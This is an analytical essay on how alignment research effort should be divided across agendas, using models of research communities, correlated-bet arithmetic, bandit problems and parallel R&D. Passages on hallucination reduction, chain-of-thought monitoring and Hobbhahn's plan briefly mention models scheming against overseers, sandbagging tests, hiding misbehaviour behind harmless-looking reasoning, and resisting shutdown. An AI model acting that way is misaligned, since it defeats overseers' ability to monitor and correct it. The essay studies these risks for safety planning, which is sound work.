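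In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, when all researchers could see what everyone else was doing, most joined the harder project, which was the right outcome. When they could see fewer of their colleagues, the majority moved to the easier project, and when they could see only those quite close to them, nobody worked on the harder one. This happened because a researcher who can't see how many others are on a project overestimates how much room is left on it.

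Disagreement about the difficulty of the projects had a milder effect. With 500 researchers, between 1% and 7% ended up on the wrong project, or up to about 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. These errors always put too many researchers on the easier project. With only 50 researchers, too many ended up on the harder project instead, and about 17% were misplaced even at the lowest level of disagreement.

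Muldoon and Weisberg also ask what it means for a method to have a 60% chance of being right. The phlogiston theory was never going to explain chemical reactions, so its chance was always zero, whatever chemists believed. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that these probabilities are the bets researchers would be willing to make. In a field where the concepts and approaches are all new, researchers have little past experience that would lead them to make the same bets.

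A public list of agendas with staff estimates, like the one Arb Research publishes, can show newcomers to alignment which agendas are crowded but not which will work. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science affect where researchers go, as well as individual choices. This must be true in alignment, where a few companies employ so many of the researchers.

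### Searching without a list

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose between two methods they already know about. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models researchers who have to discover the possibilities by moving around a map. Each square represents an approach, which is a particular combination of research question, instruments, analysis and background theory. Neighbouring squares represent similar approaches, and the height of the ground represents the significance of what a researcher would find there.

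The map has 10,201 squares and two hills, and the researchers start on flat ground where there is nothing of value. They can't see the hills from a distance. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching:

- Controls ignore everyone else. They take a step and continue if the ground rises. If it falls, they go back and try another direction.
- Followers look at the adjacent squares that someone has already visited, and move to the highest one if it is better than where they are.
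- Mavericks try to avoid approaches that other people have already taken.

In this setting, followers, who copied other people, did worse than controls, who paid no attention to them. Ten controls found both summits in 95 of 100 simulations, and these successes took a median of about 2,500 rounds and a maximum of 43,000. Ten followers never found both summits, and even 200 found both in only 12% of simulations. Most followers who started far from a hill never reached one, because they went round in circles on each other's trails or their own. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited 17% of the squares worth visiting, whereas 400 controls had visited 24% after 500.

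Groups of mavericks did far better than both. Weisberg and Muldoon also found that adding mavericks to a group of followers led the followers to discover more, and concluded that a mixture would be ideal in many fields. People sometimes cite this as a reason to fund unconventional researchers, but later work has considerably weakened that argument. In 2015, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argued that seeking novelty need not be the best way to search, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a community gains by mixing strategies. They also doubted that learning from others would help much on more complicated landscapes.

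Johanna Thoma, also writing in 2015, thought some of the original modelling choices were implausible. In her version of the landscape, a community did benefit from having both people who explore new areas and people who work through areas others have opened up. The benefit depended on researchers being reasonably willing to change topic and reasonably well informed about each other's work. Alignment researchers may not meet the first condition very well, given how long an agenda takes to learn.

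A different kind of model also supports a mixture, but for a different reason. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists looking for the true statistical model among fourteen candidates. In each round, one scientist proposes a rival to the current consensus, new data come in, and whichever of the two scores better becomes the consensus. Some scientists propose small changes to the consensus, some add complications to see where it breaks down, some ignore it and pick a candidate at random, and some repeat the previous experiment.

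The scientists who ignored the consensus helped the community find the truth sooner. But a community also wants to keep the true model once it has it, and to get results that others can reproduce. Devezer and colleagues found that a diverse community did best across these aims taken together. They also found that a community can reproduce its results and still fail to settle on the truth, so alignment researchers could not conclude from replication alone that they were on the right track.

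The model's fourteen candidates always included the true one. A funder choosing among existing alignment agendas has no guarantee that any of them is right, and the model can't be used to estimate how much to spend on looking for new ones.

### Agreeing too soon

Nobody on the landscape ever has to agree with anyone. Kevin Zollman, in papers from 2007 and 2010, studied communities whose members share their results and gradually settle on one option. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, explain the basic model with doctors who choose between two pills:

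1. Everyone knows that pill A works half the time. Pill B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. In fact it is better.
2. Each doctor starts with some degree of confidence that B is better. Those above 50% prescribe B, and the rest prescribe A.
3. After treating a few patients, each doctor updates her confidence using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with.
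4. They repeat this many times. Prescribing A teaches nobody anything about B.

If a run of bad luck takes everyone's confidence that B is better below 50%, nobody prescribes B again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

An invented example shows how easily this can start. Suppose B works 51% of the time, but doctors know only that the rate is either 51% or 49%. A doctor who is 53% confident that it is 51% gives B to ten patients, and three recover. By Bayes' rule, her confidence falls to 49%, so she switches to A. If she shares her results and her colleagues have no others, everyone whose confidence was between 50% and about 54% switches too. A pill that works 51% of the time will cure three or fewer patients out of ten about 16% of the time.

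Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. A misleading result reached only a few doctors, and the others kept prescribing B and collecting evidence. Stubbornness had a similar effect. A doctor who started out 90% confident in B would need to see 55 more failures than successes before giving up on it. In both cases the community has transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test each option before they agree. Zollman's main historical example was research on peptic ulcers.

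The two remedies don't combine well, because doctors who are both poorly connected and very stubborn may not reach agreement in any useful time. So someone who wants alignment researchers to influence each other less should first ask how stubborn they already are.

In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the model's settings and found that limited communication helped only in a narrow range of hard problems, where the options are nearly equal and researchers have little data. If pill B worked 70% of the time instead of 51%, only about 1% of ten-patient trials would show three or fewer cures. Misleading results would be too rare to be worth guarding against, and a well-connected community would reach the right answer sooner.

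The doctors' problem is hard only because their data are noisy, so they will find out which pill is better if they treat enough patients. Alignment also looks hard, but more experiments on present AI systems might not settle alignment researchers' disagreements.

In Weatherall and O'Connor's version of the model, all the doctors see all the results but give less weight to those from doctors whose beliefs differ from their own. This is fairly reasonable, since someone who seems wrong about one thing may be unreliable about others. But it can permanently divide the community into camps, even though everyone is trying to find the truth. When the doctors form beliefs on several unrelated questions, the same doctors tend to end up in the same camp on all of them, and their beliefs are generally less accurate. Alignment researchers who dismiss results from rival agendas would preserve a variety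 of approaches, but that variety would not be transient.

Astronomers have limited communication without losing trust. The Event Horizon Telescope team, which released the first picture of a black hole in 2019, wanted to be sure that the ring in the picture was real. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team kept four image-making groups apart so that they wouldn't pick up each other's expectations. Alignment researchers could similarly have separate teams test the same model and compare their findings only at the end. However, all four groups of astronomers understood their question in the same way.

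### When researchers can't agree on what counts as success

In all these models, researchers interpret results the same way. Kitcher assumes that any answer a method delivers is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Weisberg and Muldoon's researchers agree on the height of the ground, though the two philosophers admit that this is an idealisation in most real cases. Zollman's doctors agree on which patients have recovered, and Devezer and colleagues' scientists all compare models with the same statistic. Alignment has no such agreed standard, and the example of the thirty researchers can be extended to show how much difference that makes.

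Suppose a wrong method produces a convincing wrong answer as often as a right method produces a right one, and nobody can tell the answers apart. The field accepts A's answer if there is one and otherwise accepts B's. With all thirty researchers on A, the field still accepts the right answer 57% of the time. With the 18–12 split, the chance of accepting the right answer falls from 71% to 54%, because when B is right, the larger team on A has usually produced a convincing wrong answer. Splitting the researchers is now slightly worse than putting them all on A.

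The split does, however, reduce the chance of a wrong answer that nobody disputes. Such an answer is perhaps the most dangerous outcome in alignment, since a company might act on it. This happens 38% of the time when everyone works on A and 18% of the time with the split. In another 58% of cases with the split, both teams claim success, and since they can't both be right, everyone knows that at least one answer is wrong. The value of this warning depends on whether companies would wait for the researchers to resolve their disagreement.

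The two teams might agree on a test that rejects some wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If the test catches about one wrong answer in five, the 18–12 split is again more likely than concentration to end with the right answer. If it catches all of them, the split's chance of doing so returns to 71%. These numbers depend on the invented probabilities, but they suggest that a fairly weak test could restore much of the case for breadth. A funder might therefore do more good by paying for such a test than by adding a third method. It would be hard, though, to find a test that both teams would accept before they knew whose answer it would reject.

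## Are alignment agendas different enough to count as separate bets?

Adding an agenda to a portfolio helps only if it would work in some cases where all the others fail. In the models of research communities, this is mostly true by assumption. In the example of the thirty researchers, at most one of the two methods could be right, so the second always covered cases that the first missed. This may not hold for alignment agendas, because several of them may depend on the same guess about future AI systems.

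### What a shared assumption costs

Suppose a field has five agendas, each with a 20% chance of solving the problem. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

Now suppose that all five need the same assumption, such as that dangerous systems will work much like today's language models, and that this assumption is 40% likely to be true. If it is true, each agenda independently succeeds half the time. Each still has a 20% chance overall (0.4 × 0.5), so a funder who assessed them one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

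0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 39%

Agendas like these are correlated bets. The total can't go above 40%, however many of them the field adds. The table shows what the field would gain from each of three candidates for a sixth agenda.

| Sixth agenda | Its own chance | Chance that at least one of the six succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the same assumption | 20% | 39.4% | 0.6 points |
| Has nothing to do with the assumption | 10% | 44.9% | 6.1 points |
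| Works only if the assumption is false | 10% | 48.8% | 10 points |

An unrelated agenda with about a 1% chance of success would add as much as another agenda of the same kind with a 20% chance.

The last row is probably the best argument for funding agendas that contradict each other, since a false assumption can't make both fail. But the 10% depends on the agenda succeeding one time in six if the assumption is false. If nobody has much idea what would work in that case, the real figure might be nearer 1%, and the gain would shrink to one percentage point.

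A shared assumption that is very likely to be true only slightly lowers the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. If the assumption here were 90% likely and each of the five agendas still had a 20% chance overall, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%, almost as high as if they were independent. So a funder who wants variety can ignore most of what alignment researchers agree on and look for assumptions that are widely shared but doubtful.

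### How much the agendas on the 2025 list overlap

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a good place to look for such assumptions because the reviewers tried to describe the reasoning behind each entry as well as the papers it produced. Its count of about 70 agendas overstates the number of separate bets. For example, it has separate entries for iterative alignment during and after a model's initial training, although both rest on the same reasoning.

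That reasoning includes about a dozen assumptions, among them that language models might scale up to general intelligence, that progress will be fairly smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that models won't develop hidden objectives of their own during training. If twelve assumptions were all necessary, independent and 90% likely, the chance that all were true would be only 28%. This estimate is too pessimistic, since some of the assumptions are probably correlated and the work could still help if a few were false. But more people work on iterative alignment than on anything else in the review, so a doubtful assumption there affects a large part of the field.

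Interpretability has a similar problem. In sparse coding, researchers try to break a model's internal activity into features that each match a recognisable concept. Others monitor that activity for directions that correspond to ideas such as deception. In activation engineering, researchers push the activity along such directions to change what the model does. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that some interpretability techniques might fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representation. That would set back all three lines of work. Arb Research estimates that sparse coding and monitoring each occupy the equivalent of 50–100 full-time staff, and activation engineering 20–100.

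The reviewers also guessed which well-known alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They tagged about 25 entries with the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and six with the difficulty of building an AI that accepts correction. They tagged only Scientist AI with the worry that making the world safe would itself require dangerous capabilities. Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

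These tags show how well the list covers the problems, but not how correlated the agendas are. Debate and the reverse engineering of neural networks both have the tag about fooling supervisors, but debate relies on one AI exposing another's errors while reverse engineering relies on people understanding the model's internals, so one could easily work where the other failed. A set of 25 agendas on a single problem may therefore be well diversified, and the tags are more useful for finding problems that hardly anyone is working on.

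The agendas that share least with the rest tend to be tiny. By the review's estimate, three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of both human and artificial agents. One to five study how human social instincts work in the brain and whether an AI could have something similar, and one to ten work on Scientist AI. Any of these agendas may be small because it is a bad idea. But if a funder thinks one of them has even a few percent chance of working, then by the earlier arithmetic, it is a better bet than another addition to the crowded part of the list.

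The list is imperfect evidence. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader from one organisation found invented paper titles in its entry, which the reviewers have since corrected. The reviewers also say they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write papers about. The strangest agendas are therefore the most likely to be missing, so the field may be somewhat more varied than the list suggests.

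### Which agendas researchers favoured

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, six named mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks, and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model for dangerous properties by studying its behaviour from outside, and four wanted more work on governance.

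The interviewer also asked what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven respondents expected something not radically different from the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system from an unknown future paradigm. This is sensible advice for one researcher, but if everyone follows it, the field ends up with nothing for the case the other four expected.

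One respondent, Daniel Filan, doubted that the popularity of language models showed much about the future. He said that not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough.

Some respondents were pessimistic about theory. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that several theoretical programmes, including John Wentworth's and a central part of the learning-theoretic agenda, were unlikely to help. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier theoretical work because there had been no capable general models to experiment on, but he thought that the best work now was all empirical. Several respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part, so the respondents probably argued for theory less than a more representative sample would have.

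Answers like these also can't show how to divide a budget, because the direction experts think is best may not be the one where the next researcher would add most.

### Using agendas together

The arithmetic so far treats each agenda as a complete solution that either works or doesn't. In practice, a laboratory would use several methods at once. Dung and Mai call this defence in depth, a term from safety engineering for using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance of disaster is still 10%, ten times higher than with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

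To see where real techniques fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. The techniques were training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, debate, using weak models to supervise strong ones, repeatedly breaking tasks into parts for weaker AIs, interpretability-based interventions, and Scientist AI. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes but still vary notably. Their analysis was theoretical, and they accept that any prediction about how techniques would fail in new circumstances is uncertain.

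Some of the conditions they list have little to do with how a technique works. One is that developers may be unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", meaning what they give up to make a system safe, which is often performance. A company that won't accept a slower model may skip both debate and Scientist AI. Funding a technically different agenda doesn't help with this unless that agenda also has a lower safety tax.

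The techniques also differ in how easily a laboratory could combine them. Most current systems learn their capabilities in a long initial training stage, and developers then adjust their behaviour. Dung and Mai think human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong supervision and interpretability-based interventions all fit into this process quite easily. Debate and task decomposition fit less well because they assume that a system learns its capabilities and its alignment together. Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods, and researchers would need to run many experiments to find out whether it could be combined with the others.

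Funders face a dilemma because the techniques that are easiest to combine all suit one way of building AI, and may all become less useful if developers switch to another. A technique that suits a different approach offers better protection against such a change but may be useless in the meantime. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, for instance, it would help to have a training method ready that made resistance less likely.

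Two agendas can make conflicting assumptions and still be used together. AI control and iterative alignment make opposite assumptions about deception, but a laboratory can train its model by iterative alignment and then monitor it as control researchers recommend. The monitoring wastes some money if training has worked, but it may prevent a disaster if training has failed.

Other agendas look separate but depend on each other. Adam Gleave, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, noted that many plans for overseeing advanced AI have one AI system supervise another. If attackers or other AIs can easily manipulate the supervisor, the plan fails, so scalable oversight also needs robustness research to succeed. If each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of getting oversight that works is 25%. A funder who dropped robustness to concentrate on oversight might therefore fail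 at oversight too.

### When one agenda sets back another

An extra agenda can also do harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that researchers use "alignment" for at least three different ideals:

- **Task reliability:** the system does what its developers and users want.
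- **Social judiciousness:** the system doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society when people use it.
- **Takeover avoidance:** the system doesn't pursue outcomes that are bad for people and put itself beyond human control.

Their main example is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. This makes a model more reliable at its tasks and should also please someone who worries about misinformation. But someone worried about a takeover may object unless developers also take specific countermeasures, because the same work could make a misaligned model better at scheming against its overseers or at deliberately underperforming in tests.

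The example shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how large it is. Nobody knows how much a drop in hallucinations helps a model scheme, and a model that makes fewer false statements might also be easier to supervise. But even a small effect could matter when the new agenda is unlikely to succeed. In the example of the five correlated agendas, adding an unrelated agenda with a 1% chance of success would do net harm if it reduced the others' combined chance by one percentage point.

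Conflicts can arise between people who share an ideal, too. Arb Research describes chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning stays faithful during training. If another team rewards the model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text and misbehave anyway. That team would improve its own results while making the reasoning less reliable as evidence for monitoring. One reader commented under the review that control research might increase the risk of catastrophe by making early warning signs less likely. The reader gave no further argument, but the worry is reasonable if laboratories or governments would change course only after seeing one.

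Jha and colleagues recommend separate conferences and reviewer pools for the different ideals of alignment. This would help reviewers judge a paper by the right standard. But fewer people would notice when their work makes someone else's harder, which seems a serious drawback if the agendas do conflict. A remedy with a smaller downside would be for funders to ask each applicant which other agendas the project might damage.

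### An attempt to produce new agendas

If existing agendas are too alike, a funder could try to create new ones. Conjecture, an alignment company, tried this in 2022 through Adam Shimi's incubator Refine, using money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Shimi wanted more conceptual researchers, by which he meant people who propose solutions or clarify the main ideas rather than run experiments. He particularly wanted people who would develop their own radically different agendas, as Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and a few others had done.

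Shimi thought newcomers had trouble doing this because the available mentors mostly taught their own research directions. Refine therefore copied startup incubators and used a generalist mentor, at first Shimi himself, who could criticise many kinds of idea without steering people towards one agenda. The programme ran from August to October 2022. Participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how anyone could come to know things about alignment. For the other ten weeks, they came up with ideas, got feedback and wrote. They received a stipend, travel and housing, and worked together first in France and later in London.

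Shimi was looking for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking. Of the five he chose, four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had a lot of contact with the alignment field, two had thought about the problem a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to assess some of the results.

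A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi assessed it in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* and gave it 0 out of 5 on its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

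Participants did benefit in other ways. They wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, though he also heard negative feedback.

Shimi blamed the failure on not having pursued the aim hard enough in three respects. First, he had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities in which concern about AI risk is common. The applicants were therefore quite similar, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Second, he had not selected strictly enough for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment immediately, could work independently, generated their own ideas, and could change their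 minds after mistakes. All five fell short on at least one of these criteria. Third, the programme had spent most of its time on two of his own frameworks and on feedback, when participants should have started with a broad survey of existing work and exercises in finding flaws in it.

The diagnosis about recruitment is convincing, because it's hard to get uncorrelated ideas from people who read the same websites. The proposal for a tour of existing work is less obviously right. A tour may save participants from spending three months reinventing an idea that others have already refuted, but learning the state of the art is also how people pick up a field's shared assumptions, and they may then never think of anything unusual. Perhaps participants should write down their own approach before the tour begins.

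Zero out of five is weak evidence that incubators can't produce new agendas. Even if each participant had a 20% chance of founding one, an extraordinary rate, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. A few weeks is also very early to judge. Three years later, Arb Research listed one participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, among researchers who study how structures form inside a neural network during training, though this doesn't show that Refine led him there.

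Shimi also came to doubt the aim of creating researchers who might later find the right direction, because it leaves the hardest question, what somebody concretely needs to do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this might be the right approach if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own. But he had a plan and thought that most people who ran training programmes were better at it than he was, so Conjecture planned no second round. These are good reasons for Shimi to stop, but they don't show that a funder should, since a funder usually can't solve the problem personally and has to rely on other people's ideas.

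### Learning from a mentor

Shimi was happy to leave the job to programmes such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). MATS describes its agendas as a diverse portfolio, but it creates variety in almost the opposite way from Refine. One commenter on Shimi's assessment explained that MATS is an apprenticeship in which each participant has a mentor, and that it doesn't emphasise radically new agendas. Another commenter, who had taken part in the 2021–22 pilot, remembered that round as more open-ended than the later ones.

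An apprenticeship can keep a small agenda going. Three good apprentices could double the size of an agenda with three researchers, and they would become useful much sooner than people starting from nothing. MATS can also shift the balance between agendas through its choice of mentors. It is less suited to finding an agenda that no mentor holds, and at the time of Shimi's assessment it recruited almost entirely from the same communities as Refine.

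Whether the MATS agendas are separate bets or correlated ones depends on what the mentors disagree about. Ten mentors with different methods may still all expect future AI to resemble current language models, and a list of topics won't reveal that shared assumption. It would be more useful to ask each mentor which discovery would make their agenda worthless, and then count how many name the same one. Larger funders, such as the UK's Alignment Project, could ask their grantees the same question.

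### When agreement is good evidence

One good reason for alignment researchers to work on the same thing, however, is that it's the right thing to work on. Wentworth regards it as a good sign when researchers come to similar views independently. The mathematician Abram Demski describes something like this in a quote at the end of Arb Research's review. For a decade, he had seen research partners drift apart over deep differences of taste. Then in 2025 he noticed that he and his usual colleagues seemed to have "arrived at a shared space" after exploring in many directions.

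Such agreement is much weaker evidence when researchers have copied each other. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agenda is equally likely to be promising or hopeless, and that a researcher who examines it carefully will endorse it 60% of the time if it's promising and 40% of the time if it's hopeless. If five researchers examine it separately and all endorse it, the probability that it's promising rises to 88%. If only one examines it and the other four copy that person's judgment, an outsider still sees five experts who agree, but the probability is only 60%.

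Four of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that people in the field didn't think for themselves enough, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer to others without realising it. Funding could also make researchers' choices less independent. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is listed as a funder in more than twenty entries in Arb Research's review, which it also paid for. Those entries include some very different agendas, so the foundation clearly doesn't insist on one approach, but researchers who need a grant still have a reason to choose work that its staff would find plausible.

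Demski's experience is somewhere in between. He and his colleagues had spent years exploring in different directions, so they are less likely to have simply copied each other. But they were already talking regularly, and the change began when he discussed one of his talks with a colleague from the group. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the group, with different training, had reached the same view.

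Researchers may also agree on an agenda for a reason that has little to do with whether it would solve the problem. Hubinger favoured empirical work partly because more capable models had made it much easier to do well. If hundreds of people move to empirical work for this reason, each may be making a good decision, but their numbers are mostly evidence that experiments have become easier, and much weaker evidence that the results will apply to systems far more capable than today's.

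Agreement is more convincing when it goes against people's interests. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, after disappointing results on practical tasks. The team had reason to defend a method it had invested heavily in, so its decision to cut back is better evidence than the same criticism from a rival. To judge whether a consensus is real, a funder could start by finding people who changed their minds against their own interests and asking what persuaded them.

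## Does a short deadline favour concentrating effort?

Researchers who give up on a disappointing method need time to try another. If AI systems powerful enough to make an alignment failure catastrophic arrive within two or three years, there may be no time for a second attempt. Some people conclude that the field should put most of its effort into the few methods that could be ready by then. But a short deadline could also be a reason to try every method at once, since there is no time to try them in turn. Which response is better depends largely on how many researchers the field has and how long it takes to test an agenda.

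### Planning for 2027

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagines an AI laboratory that is sure it will build AGI by 2027. The laboratory will carry out any safety plan he suggests that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought 2027 was plausible. His median forecast was that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory in 2027, and that a year later AI companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers.

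Hobbhahn assumes that, with two or three years left, nobody will make a major breakthrough in interpretability or scalable oversight, so a laboratory will have to rely on better versions of the tools it already has. He calls working out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet". An agenda that needs ten years, however likely it is to succeed, can't help a company that has to act in two unless automated researchers can finish it in time.

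Researchers' time also becomes scarcer. A hundred researchers can do 2,000 researcher-years of work before a deadline twenty years away, but only 200 before one two years away. Recruiting helps less too, because a newcomer who needs eighteen months of training would have only six months left to contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that the field would then be short of people rather than money. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully with so little time to start new projects.

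A method also has to suit the systems that companies are building. Hobbhahn assumes that the first AGI will be a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with extra software around it and a lot of training by reward. Krakovna valued agendas that prepare for unfamiliar designs, but such agendas are less valuable under a short deadline, because an unfamiliar design is much less likely to replace the transformer within two years than within twenty.

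This is a good case for cutting back on slow agendas, but not for choosing only one or two fast ones. Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements are that nobody can steal the model and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming against its developers. To meet them, he would give priority to monitoring, control, evaluations, security, research on how scheming develops, and keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful. Monitoring that reasoning would be the main defence and control the backup, but they would switch roles if the reasoning stopped being faithful.

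So Hobbhahn's plan concentrates on methods that could be ready soon but keeps some variety among them. He thinks a better plan would combine measures that fail for different reasons, and he would like to see experiments on whether they do. For example, researchers could test whether a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses the same bad behaviour as a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. Probes could supply some of this variety, and he says a laboratory could run thousands of simple ones at almost no extra cost, although it would still have to build good datasets to train and test them.

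A short deadline doesn't always favour quick projects, either. Some security measures a company will need when it automates its research may take years to develop, so they will be ready in time only if the company starts early. People with the same timelines can also disagree about what to concentrate on. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that it assumes governments won't react in time. Someone who expected governments to act might spend the same two years explaining the risks to senior policymakers and drafting proposals for a national or international AI project.

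Hobbhahn asks people who expect AGI later only to treat his timeline as plausible, perhaps more than 10% likely, and says there should therefore be a plan for it. A 10% chance is a good reason for some people to prepare, but not for the whole field to abandon all work that would take longer.

### How many tries are left

Mathematicians study the choice between exploring and exploiting through bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In these problems, a gambler has a fixed number of plays on several machines with different chances of paying out, and wants to win as often as possible.

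Suppose a known option succeeds 55% of the time, and an untried option is equally likely to have any success rate from 0% to 100%. The untried option succeeds 50% of the time on average, so anyone with only one try should take the known option.

With two tries, it's slightly better to start with the untried option. If it succeeds, Bayes' rule raises its expected success rate to two thirds, so it's worth using again. If it fails, its expected rate falls to one third, and it's better to switch to the known option. The expected number of successes is

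0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 1.108

Using the known option twice gives 1.10. The table shows the results for more tries, if the person always makes the best choice after the first try.

| Tries left | Expected successes from the known option alone | Expected successes from starting with the untried option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.96 |

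The first try lowers expected successes by 0.05 however many tries follow, but with more tries the person has more chances to use what it taught them. With very many tries, the average rises to about 0.65 successes per try.

The result with two tries is so close that raising the known option's success rate from 55% to 56% would reverse it. But the general pattern supports Hobbhahn. People with little time left should mostly use what they already know to be fairly good, because they will have few chances to benefit from discovering something better.

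### When one success is enough

A gambler adds up winnings, whereas alignment researchers may need only one method that works by the deadline. This changes the calculation.

If a laboratory has two tries and needs one success, using the known option twice succeeds with probability 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. Using the untried option first and then the known one succeeds 77.5% of the time, so exploring is now slightly worse, even with two tries. Its main benefit was finding an option good enough to use again, which a laboratory that has already succeeded doesn't need.

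This assumes that a second attempt at the same method still has a 55% chance of success after the first fails. That would be reasonable if failures were mostly bad luck, but a research agenda can fail because its method doesn't work, and then trying it again won't help. Suppose instead that the known method has a 55% chance of working at all, the other method has a 50% chance, and these chances are independent. Using both attempts on the known method then succeeds 55% of the time, while trying each method once succeeds 77.5% of the time.

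A field that needs only one success should repeat its best method if most failures are bad luck, and try different methods if most failures happen because the method was wrong. Alignment agendas often rest on incompatible assumptions, so many of their failures would probably be due to a wrong method. But a team can also fail because it ran a promising project badly, in which case giving the same agenda to another team might be better than starting a new agenda.

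The other difference is that a gambler can play a second machine a few seconds after the first, while testing an agenda can take years. In the earlier example, five independent agendas each have a 20% chance of working. If testing each one takes ten people two years, ten researchers with ten years can test all five in turn, which gives them the full 67% chance of finding at least one that works. They would need an average of only 3.4 tests, because they can stop after a success.

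If the deadline is two years away, the same ten researchers can test only one agenda, with a 20% chance of success. Splitting them into five pairs would be worse, because each agenda needs more than two people. But fifty researchers could test all five agendas at once and get back to 67%. A short deadline therefore favours concentration in a small field and breadth in a large one.

The fifty researchers also have no time to compare results, because their five tests finish on the day of the deadline. If nobody can tell which methods work and the company can use only one, choosing at random gives it a 20% chance of success, the same as if the field had tested only one agenda. Parallel work is much more useful if the company can combine the methods or if researchers finish early enough to compare them.

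### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Military planners faced a similar choice during the Cold War, when they often wanted new weapons quickly but didn't know which design would work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the research organisation RAND, Nelson (1959) argued that running several projects at once could be efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development.

Nelson published a better-known version in 1961, with the example of a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numbers:

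1. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test.
2. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish.
3. Otherwise, the design is a poor one that needs another $100 million and 50 months.
4. If several prototypes have good designs, the Air Force picks one of them at random. If none does, it finishes one of the poor designs.

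Building one prototype costs an expected $90 million in total and takes an expected 58 months. Building two at once is faster and cheaper. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it reduces the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time. The Air Force could test one, abandon it if the design is poor, and start another. The table compares these strategies, and its last column shows the chance of finishing within 40 months under Nelson's assumptions.

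| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of finishing within 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | 78% |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | 87% |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 months | 40% |

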